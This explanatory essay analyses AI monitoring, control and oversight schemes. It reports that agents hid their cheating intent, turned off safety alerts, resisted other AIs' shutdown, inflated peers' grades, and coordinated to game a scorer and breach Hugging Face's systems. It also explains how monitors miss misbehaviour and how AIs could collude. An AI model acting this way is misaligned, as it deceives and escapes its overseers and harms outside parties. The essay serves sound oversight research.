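In the city's example, about one flag in twelve was real. The share can be far smaller when harm is rarer. Suppose a company runs a million sessions, 100 of them bad, and its monitor has the 80 per cent detection rate from the sandbagging test. The monitor flags 80 of the bad sessions. If it also flags 5 per cent of the 999,900 harmless ones, it raises about 50,000 false flags, and only about one flag in 626 is real.

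In general, if a share $\pi$ of sessions is bad, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}.$$

When bad sessions are this rare, raising the detection rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. A perfect detection rate would add only 20 real alarms to the 80, and still only about one alarm in 500 would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent would help much more by removing about 45,000 false alarms.

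A second stage can filter out most of the false alarms. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 72 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so about one in eight is now real. If a person spends 20 minutes on each alarm, review time falls from nearly 16,700 hours to about 190. But the company now misses 28 of the 100 bad sessions instead of 20. A developer that reports only the first stage's detection rate would overstate how many bad sessions reach a person.

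The second stage's rates in this calculation are its rates on the alarms it receives. If the developer measured them on ordinary sessions instead, the calculation also assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently. The second stage must then catch the 80 flagged bad sessions as often as it catches other bad ones, and clear the 50,000 false alarms as often as it clears other harmless sessions.

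The two stages are unlikely to make independent mistakes if they use similar models or read the same evidence. Harmless sessions that looked suspicious to the first stage may also look suspicious to the second. If the second stage keeps 20 per cent of these false alarms instead of 1 per cent, about 10,000 remain, and only one alarm in 140 is real. The developer can avoid overestimating the second stage by measuring it on cases that the first stage has already flagged. Giving the second stage different evidence, as OpenAI does with its network logs, should also make the two stages' mistakes less alike.

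The second stage cannot catch the 20 bad sessions that the first stage missed, because it never receives them. OpenAI's approach of passing on a random 5 per cent of the unflagged traffic would send it about one of the 20 on average. This would also add about 47,500 sessions to the second stage's work, nearly doubling it.

Hall and Thompson's more hopeful conclusion, about estimating how common misbehaviour is, also depends on the numbers. If the monitor flags a share $s$ of all sessions, the share that is really bad is

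$$\pi = \frac{s-f}{d-f}.$$

Suppose the same monitor flags 12.5 per cent of a company's sessions. The estimated share of bad sessions is then $(0.125-0.05)/(0.80-0.05)$, or 10 per cent, even though nobody knows exactly which sessions are bad. This method works well for common faults, such as cheating on programming tests, but badly for the 100 sessions in a million, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate would change that estimate by about 1,300 sessions.

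### Reading the agent's reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought may detect a plan before the agent acts on it. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's models often stated outright that they intended to cheat, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and that another model could flag this by reading their reasoning. OpenAI now uses the word "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

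A METR researcher's test at Anthropic suggests how much it can help monitors to read an AI's written planning. The researcher spent weeks inside the company, playing the part of an AI trying to get past its monitors. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher succeeded with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion depends on models having to plan in writing, as the researcher did, and on monitors reading what they write.

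A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In the most serious incident that Anthropic assessed in September, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and the model kept repeating this in its reasoning despite clear evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors would have missed the incident because they accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake.

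noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports the figures from Anthropic's assessment. With the reasoning visible, the offline monitor for reckless behaviour flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the same actions one at a time, without the rest of the session. The copies identified the results as coming from real systems in 79 per cent of cases, whereas the model had done so for only 1 per cent of its actions during the incident. The evidence was therefore detectable in the results, but the context of the session seems to have led both the model and the monitor to discount it.

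noze concludes that reasoning should not be a monitor's main input, because the system under surveillance wrote it. That goes further than the figures allow. They come from one harmful session, so they don't show how many harmless actions the monitor would flag without the reasoning. In the city's case, the chain of thought might be the only evidence that three departments had happened to order the same thing. Removing it could turn many innocent coincidences into alarms.

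noze's other suggestion is easier to support. A fresh copy of a model, without the accumulated context, could check the evidence from time to time. A developer could also run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and escalate a case when the results differ a lot. This would have brought the Mythos 5 incident to someone's attention, but nobody has shown how many false alarms it would add.

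Other monitors did better on the same incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, caught the behaviour reliably. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7 per cent of an unreleased research model's actions, because that session looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise.

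The offline monitors, by contrast, caught the research model's incident and missed the one involving Mythos 5. Because the two kinds of monitor missed different incidents, together they would have caught all three that Anthropic studied in depth. Three incidents are far too few to establish that the two kinds fail independently, but they show why a company might prefer two different monitors to two copies of its best one.

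Anthropic later ran a similar check on less serious cases, in which Claude had, for example, submitted real government forms during tests. Its new safeguards blocked every case, according to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Like OpenAI's replay, this was a company's own test on incidents it already knew about.

### How training can teach concealment

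If developers lower a model's reward when a monitor catches it cheating during training, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way the monitor does not notice.

Suppose a model can cheat on a task for a reward of 1, or try honestly and succeed 40 per cent of the time, which earns 0.4 on average. The developer subtracts 2 whenever the monitor flags the cheating. If $q$ is the probability of a flag, cheating earns more than honesty when

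$$1-2q > 0.4, \quad \text{or} \quad q < 0.3.$$

The monitor nearly always flags a model that writes out its plan to cheat, so training discourages open cheating. But if leaving the plan out of the model's reasoning reduces the chance of a flag, $q$, to 0.2, silent cheating earns an average reward of 0.6, more than honest work earns. Training then makes silent cheating more likely, and the developer sees fewer flags.

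In OpenAI's 2025 study, penalising "bad thoughts" led models to hide their intent but did not stop most of the misbehaviour. The company recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even though the unedited text might then be unsuitable for users. Another model could summarise or clean it up.

OpenAI follows a similar rule in its current monitoring. When a monitor flags an attempt during training, the company doesn't change the attempt's reward or remove it from the training data. If the model cheated and scored well, training still makes cheating more likely. The developer has to fix the task that rewarded the cheating, which takes longer than subtracting points. Anthropic is revising its training tasks so that they don't reward models for getting around restrictions. It has also added a monitor to higher-risk training environments and made changes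 meant to avoid giving models a reason to evade it.

A model's reasoning may become less informative even without a direct penalty. OpenAI acknowledges that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. In its documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, it reports that the newer model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that such monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

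In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks and that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

People disagree about how far better monitoring can go. In July, Dean W. Ball of OpenAI argued that "the solution lies in careful measurement and monitoring". Mowshowitz, who quoted him in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, replied that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a time bomb, because each patch removes the misbehaviour that people can see and leaves the rest. The calculation above shows how training could produce that result, but not how often this happens in practice.

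A fall in the number of flags could mean that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that the company's measurements depend on what the monitors can detect. OpenAI therefore also uses AI auditors that change a model's tasks and surroundings to provoke misbehaviour, and checks whether its safeguards still detect it. These audits have found models that used other people's credentials or made up replacement records without disclosing it. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

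## AI police and AIs that check each other

If AI police wrongly stop a payment, a supplier goes unpaid, and if they wrongly shut down the purchasing agent, the whole city stops buying. How freely the police should use a power depends on how much it stops and how easily people can undo it. The city might divide the powers like this:

| Power | What stops | Who authorises it | How people undo it |
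|---|---|---|---|
| Block | One action, such as a payment | The police AI, under a rule from the council | Release the payment |
| Revoke access | Everything that needs a particular account | The police AI for four hours, then the purchasing officer | Restore the account |
| Isolate | Contact with other systems, while the agent keeps running | The purchasing officer, or the police AI during an attack | Reconnect the agent |
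| Shut down | All of the agent's work | The purchasing officer and a second official | Restart from a saved copy |

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, recommends separate controls over an AI's credentials, money, computing power, network access and model files, so that people can cut off any one of them. This commentator's essay doesn't test the idea, but the advice makes sense for the city, because its bank could refuse the agent's payments even if nobody at city hall could stop the program.

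Whether to act on a flag depends on how likely it is to be right. Let $p$ be that probability, $H$ the loss that acting would prevent and $C$ the cost of acting by mistake. Acting is worthwhile when

$$pH > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

About one in twelve of the city's flags was right, so $p$ is about 8 per cent. Suppose a fraudulent payment would cost the city 50,000 dollars. If holding a genuine payment for a few hours costs 300 dollars, a hold is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above 0.6 per cent. If a day without the agent costs 100,000 dollars, a shutdown to stop the same fraud is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 67 per cent. At 218 flags a week, police that responded to each one with a shutdown would order about 31 shutdowns a day. The city could let the police hold a payment after one flag and investigate during the delay, before anyone considers a shutdown.

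People also need a way to contest a block. A supplier could appeal to the purchasing officer, who should check evidence that the police did not produce, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number the city already had. The rules must also set a default for when the officer doesn't answer. A held payment can wait until morning, because a late payment is easy to fix. A held order for road salt might go through after two hours unless somebody confirms the block. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would pause certain activity when it could not quickly resolve a security alert, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

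People can reverse an AI's shutdown only if the model still exists. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the July attack. This preserved the model, although METR's investigators could not run it themselves.

### Guardians, a single force or rivals

The Etzionis wanted guardians that are separate from the systems they check. In *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI*, they imagine a bank that tells its software designers that their program must ignore race, and stand-ins for race such as ZIP codes, when it sorts loan applications. The program still rejects African-American applicants whose credit scores are as good as those of successful white applicants. A guardian could examine the program to find out whether the fault lay in its original design or in what it later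 learned from data. The answer would matter in court, because the law treats deliberate offences more harshly.

They admitted that nobody had a satisfactory answer to the question of who guards the guardian. As a partial solution, they proposed that different parties design several guardians, which would check one another. But if the bank's program and the guardian both run on the same company's AI model, the guardian may have the same blind spots, even though a different firm sells it.

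Turchin's AI police would be a single worldwide system. In his plan, the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower would build a narrow AI, one that handles only particular tasks such as surveillance and prediction. They would use it to gain a decisive advantage over other countries, and then to watch anyone who might build a dangerous AI. He preferred a narrow AI because a superintelligent one, such as Goertzel's, would be hard to control. A single system could not collude with others, but it would have no rival to catch its mistakes, and a bad rule would take effect everywhere at once.

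Brin's AIs would compete, and people would reward them for exposing one another's misconduct. Such a reward could encourage AIs to accuse their rivals of anything, so false accusations need a penalty. If a correct accusation earns $R$ and a wrong one costs $F$, an AI that wants the reward gains by making an accusation when the probability that it is correct is above

$$\frac{F}{R+F}.$$

If the reward for a correct accusation equals the penalty for a false one, the AI should accuse only when it is more than 50 per cent sure. A penalty of one ninth of the reward lowers this threshold to 10 per cent. People could therefore adjust how many accusations they receive, but somebody would still have to decide which ones are true.

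### The dispute over collusion

Using several AIs as guardians or rivals helps only if they act against one another when needed. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for self-interested AIs far more capable than people. He recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

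Drexler would divide a large task among many systems instead of giving it to one very capable AI. Some models would compete to propose plans and criticise them. People would choose a plan, with advice from AIs that compete to find problems in it. Specialised agents would then carry out the plan in small steps, while other AIs monitored the budget and schedule and reported to people.

Collusion is easiest for a few similar AIs that communicate freely, can see what the others do over many rounds, and can succeed even if some drop out. It is easier still if they all know that these conditions hold. Drexler would reverse each condition. He would use many AIs with different training and opposing goals, and limit which ones can communicate. Each would make one decision at a time, without a record of earlier decisions or much knowledge of the wider situation. Any honest critic could then expose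 a deception. He thinks designers have ordinary reasons to work this way. For example, anyone who wants a reliable answer will ask several different models and have others look for mistakes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, take the opposite view in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the plan to putting a few children nominally in charge of a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start in warring factions, which helps the children, and the children offer treasure to anyone who reports a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the children to lose power once the sociopaths can simply take the treasure.

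A plotter's choice shows where the two sides differ. Suppose an AI receives $R$ for reporting a plot, or a share worth $G$ if the plot goes ahead and succeeds, which happens with probability $q$. Reporting pays better when

$$R > qG.$$

If the share is worth 1,000 times the reward, reporting is the better choice only while the plot has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of success. Yudkowsky and Soares think $G$ would be enormous, because AIs with other goals would lose their only chance at the resources of the universe if people obtained a superintelligence that served them. They therefore expect such AIs to look hardest for ways to cooperate with each other when people are close to obtaining one. Drexler's precautions are meant to keep $q$ so low that even a very large $G$ would not make a plot worthwhile.

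Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the precautions would work. They point out that separately trained models can already send each other secret messages, which would weaken any limit on communication. A monitor has to be capable enough to recognise the other AIs' tricks, but one that capable might betray people itself. They add that people could catch a dishonest AI and still not know how to build an honest one.

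How alike the plotters are also makes a large difference. Suppose 20 AIs know about a plot and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the probability of at least one report is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

If all 20 are copies that decide alike, the probability is 5 per cent. With five copies each of four models, it is 19 per cent, assuming that copies of the same model decide alike and different models decide independently. Running more copies of the same model as monitors therefore adds little protection against a plot. Even the 64 per cent may be too high, because plotters that can predict which AIs will report them can leave those AIs out.

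Drexler's argument therefore depends on whether designers can build AIs that really decide differently from one another. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs capable enough to matter will find a way to cooperate anyway. Nobody can test this on superintelligent AIs yet, but researchers have measured how similar current models are.

### Shared mistakes and favouritism

AIs can also fail together without colluding. Suppose each of three monitors misses 20 per cent of harmful cases. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2$, or 0.8 per cent, of harmful cases. But if half of each monitor's misses are cases that all of them miss, the three together miss about 10 per cent, and adding a hundred more monitors with the same blind spot would not bring the rate below 10 per cent.

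*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces a measure of how much language models' mistakes overlap. It corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two models that each get 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 82 per cent even if their mistakes are independent. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. If the city used the two best models available, one to buy and one to check, the checker might make the same mistakes as the buyer and also rate its work too generously.

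Later studies estimated how many independent judges a panel of AIs is really worth. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical, the usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent ones. Shared information causes the same problem for the jury theorem.

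Using different models helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when they all agreed. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training, and 0.24 on average between different models. At those correlations, nine near-copies would be worth about 2.3 independent judges, and nine different models about 3.1. The judges assessed text, so these figures may not hold for monitors that read different kinds of evidence.

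AIs may favour each other in more than the scores they give. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether five models behaved as though other AIs' welfare mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most, for example by offering support to an AI assistant that expressed distress. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both showed more consideration for copies from their own model family than for other models. Opus 4.8 also showed more consideration when the other AI was larger or expressed more distress. The researchers measured only behaviour and could not establish its cause. They did not test police work, but warn that such consideration could make misaligned AIs more likely to cooperate. A city might therefore want to keep a suspect agent's pleas away from the police AI that decides whether to stop it.

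### Whether one AI will shut down another

Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford assigned AI agents to oversee another AI and switch it off if necessary. In 38.3 per cent of cases, the agent tried to prevent the other AI's shutdown, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language report based on coverage in the German newspaper Bild. Some agents cited ethical reasons. One compared shutting down the other system to murder if this would destroy data connected with its memory or identity. If that objection affects behaviour, agents might obstruct fewer shutdowns when a copy is saved, but the report doesn't mention a test of this.

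Suppose the city gives two police AIs the power to shut down the purchasing agent, and each obstructs a shutdown 38.3 per cent of the time, independently of the other. If either can complete the shutdown alone, it fails only when both obstruct it, about 15 per cent of the time. But if either can stop the other from acting, the shutdown fails when at least one obstructs it, about 62 per cent of the time. So a second police AI helps only if it can't block the first. If the two are copies that behave alike, the failure rate stays at 38.3 per cent in both arrangements.

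A team led by the computer scientist Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, found that models may protect another AI even when nobody has mentioned protection. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that models inflated the other AI's grades or interfered with its shutdown, and that some graded accurately only when they appeared to be under observation.

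Results varied widely with the model and its history with the other AI. Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения* reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with another AI's shutdown in about 15 per cent of cases when that AI was not a partner, and nearly always when it was an ally. Claude models more often objected openly on moral grounds. An open refusal is much easier for an AI police force to handle, because a person can give the job to another system.

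Given the gap between 15 per cent and nearly always, a city could assign police AIs that have never worked with the agent they are checking, and change them regularly so they don't build up a shared history. These scenarios were staged, though, and the rates may be quite different in ordinary work.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Many tasks turned out to be impossible. Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these tasks accounted for 93 per cent of the discussion between agents.

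That discussion had begun on 12 May, when an agent asked for a file through a software store that many of the agents shared, and other agents replied. On 4 July, the agents' activity made the store fail. OpenAI revoked their credentials, rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board, because the shared store still let them leave messages in another way.

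Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

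Most of the agents' joint work went into tricking the program that scored the test. The agents believed the program would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have passed with answers they had already worked out. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents also developed rules for pausing work and vetoing proposals, although one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step.

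On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for information about the scorer. About 700 took part in the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Nearly every agent on the board during the attack joined it, so most of the remaining 500 or so had probably stopped running or left the board earlier, rather than refused. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. In a rare case of one agent restraining another, a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed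 the plan dropped it.

No agent alerted a person. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. One agent that found a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it sent the message to the board. According to Xakep, OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until several days after it ended.

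If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 5 per cent chance of reporting, at least one would almost certainly have done so. That none did suggests that each agent's chance was below about 0.25 per cent, assuming they acted independently. At 0.25 per cent, a group of 20 independent plotters would produce a report only about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the earlier example. But about 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of the same research model, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what other models would do.

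These agents had no instructions to watch one another, and no misbehaviour monitor was running. The incident is therefore not a test of AI police. It does show which of Drexler's precautions were missing:

| Drexler's precaution | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Many AIs | About 1,200 agents used the board |
| Different AIs with opposing goals | Most attackers ran the same model and wanted to trick the same scorer |
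| Limited communication | OpenAI intended none, but the agents created a shared board |
| Single decisions, with little view of others' actions | Agents worked for days and posted their results |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | The board told new arrivals what others had found |
| One defector can stop the plan | One agent refused and the attack continued |

Only the first precaution was in place, so the incident doesn't refute Drexler's design. It shows that limits on communication can be hard to maintain, because the agents twice got around OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. Varying the agents might not have been enough either, since SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that agents running different models and working on different tests cooperated on the message boards.

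The agents' willingness to take risks for one another is also a problem for Brin's approach, because an AI that already gives up its own score to help others may not respond to a reward for exposing them. METR used an AI analyst to classify the motives of 100 attackers. The analyst found that 21 had mentioned helping other agents, while 97 had wanted information about the scorer or access to it. The two motives often overlapped, so rewards might still influence many of the attackers.

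METR's investigation also depended on one AI checking others. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the attackers. These AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the behaviour.

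METR did not catch an analyst lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The analysts' search for agents that considered alerting people initially returned ten hits. After people or analysts removed some false hits, three to six agents remained. A different model might have found more, but an alert that reached OpenAI's staff in time would probably have left other signs.

Some of the agents that stayed silent had reasoned that they had nobody to tell. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing even when this breaks a duty of confidentiality, and that designers should perhaps require them to. The city could give its agents a direct line to the purchasing officer and tell them when to use it. It could then plant fake plots among them and count how many agents report one. The measured rate could replace the assumed 5 per cent,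 at least for plots that the agents don't recognise as tests.

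## Recursive oversight and its limits

The city could plant plots to measure how often its agents report one another. Somebody would still have to check the AI that reads the reports, and then somebody would have to check that checker. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who guards the guards. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), where he said that every guard seems to need another guard, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

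### How economists end the regress

Hurwicz's simplest solution is a circle of three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched without adding a fourth. The circle works only if watching a guard makes that guard honest.

It also fails if all three guards agree to share the treasure. Hurwicz describes a similar case in which members of an agency took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed part of it on to their own. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation. Hurwicz thinks the officials acted out of self-interest, because the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

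He also mentions guards whose ethics rule out corruption, voters who can remove corrupt officials, and devices that need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. A bank that refuses every transfer above a fixed limit would similarly protect the city, even if its AI monitors were dishonest.

In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010), David Rahman, another economist, looked for a way to make a monitor do its job when nobody can see whether it is paying attention. He begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the money in the till with each night's bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one every night without counting. If she pays a bonus for reporting no mismatch, he can report that without counting too. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie or to count.

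In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid.

Suppose Ann takes money on a share $t$ of nights, and counting costs Bob $c$ in effort. She pays $k/t$ for correctly reporting a mismatch and $k/(1-t)$ for correctly reporting none. If Bob never counts and always gives the same answer, he earns $k$ a night on average, whichever answer he chooses. If he counts, he is always right and earns $2k-c$. Counting is therefore worthwhile when

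$$k > c.$$

A city could reward an AI monitor this way by planting fraudulent invoices. With $k=1$ and one planted invoice in every 50, the monitor would earn 50 for catching a planted invoice and about 1.02 for clearing an ordinary one. The reward for a catch must grow as planted invoices become rarer, reaching 10,000 when only one invoice in 10,000 is planted.

A city would have to change the scheme before using it. Bob loses his wage if he reports a mismatch on a night when Ann took nothing, even if a waiter really stole. This doesn't happen in Rahman's model, because the worker has no reason to misbehave as long as the monitor is honest. A purchasing agent might misbehave anyway, so the city should investigate a flag on an ordinary invoice before withholding the monitor's reward. Rahman also acknowledges that the scheme is vulnerable to collusion, since the worker could tell the monitor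 which occasions are tests.

Ann doesn't need anyone else to check Bob, because she knows how much money she took. This kind of check works only for questions that somebody can already answer. The city can plant an invoice with a false bank account, but not a kind of contract flaw that nobody at city hall understands.

### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive oversight is meant for work that people can't judge unaided. People oversee one AI, which helps them oversee a stronger one, and so on. Leike and colleagues proposed learning a reward function from the user and extending this approach to harder tasks through recursive reward modelling.

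The city could apply it to the ten-year waste contract in three steps. First, people train assistants on small jobs they can check themselves, such as adding up a price table or finding every clause that mentions early termination. Next, the panel uses those assistants to compare whole contracts, and its choices train a reward model for contract drafting. Finally, the drafting agent trained on that reward model becomes an assistant for an even harder task, such as judging a plan for all of the city's waste services. The method assumes that judging work is easier than producing it, and that people can divide the judging into parts their current assistants can handle.

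OpenAI tested a closely related idea in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The company trained a model to summarise short sections of a book, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the entire book. The final summaries were sensible, but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5 per cent of books.

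Dividing the work can hide problems that involve several parts. A summary of chapter two may leave out a detail that becomes important only in chapter thirty, and a person who sees only the later summaries can't tell that anything is missing. In the waste contract, a definition on page 4 might look harmless to one assistant and a price formula on page 90 to another, although together they double the price in year six.

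One response is to add a level of criticism instead of dividing the work further. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of that critique is easier still. Its experiments gave encouraging results. But the later critics will have nothing useful to judge if no critic notices how page 4 of a document affects page 90.

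### Debate

In debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

Suppose one AI tells the panel that the waste contract is cheaper than the present service. Its opponent replies that the price doubles in year six. The first AI denies this, the opponent quotes the price formula, and the panel has to check only that formula. If an argument has ten parts, each with ten parts, and each of those with ten more, it rests on 1,000 basic claims. If the debate follows one disputed part at each level, the panel reaches a single basic claim after three choices.

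In the original experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with random pixels, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two AIs arguing for different digits chose the pixels.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in natural language in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read and quote from a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Having an opponent matters a great deal when the judge can't check the source. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, more capable AIs persuaded the judges more often and so made them less accurate.

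An honest debater may be unable to show what is wrong with a long argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Suppose an AI supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but has only a 1 per cent chance of picking the bad step at random. The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a sound argument with 100 steps would look the same.

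Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. It gives the two AIs different jobs:

1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover says whether each probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on one of the smaller claims, until it reaches something that a person can judge.

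The estimator doesn't have to find the bad step. If it thinks that one of the 100 steps is wrong but doesn't know which, it can give each step a 99 per cent chance of being right. Treating the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are right is then only

$$0.99^{100} = 37\%,$$

so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that the estimates are wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the mistake is either.

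Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest AI can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that the arguments are stable. In a stable argument, small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. The 100-step argument is not stable, because raising each step's chance of being right from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the chance that they all hold from 37 to 90 per cent. The protocol is therefore most useful for questions that have a stable argument, with several independent reasons for the conclusion. Nobody knows how many important questions have one, and the proof doesn't show whether people can judge such debates well.

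### Weak models that supervise strong ones

Weak-to-strong supervision requires less of the overseer. The stronger model learns from a weaker model's imperfect answers, and researchers measure whether it outperforms the weaker one. This could work because the stronger model may already be able to do the task and need only a rough indication of what people want.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it answer new questions, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those answers and compared it with an identical model trained on the correct ones. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

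$$\frac{\text{large model with weak teacher} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{large model with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

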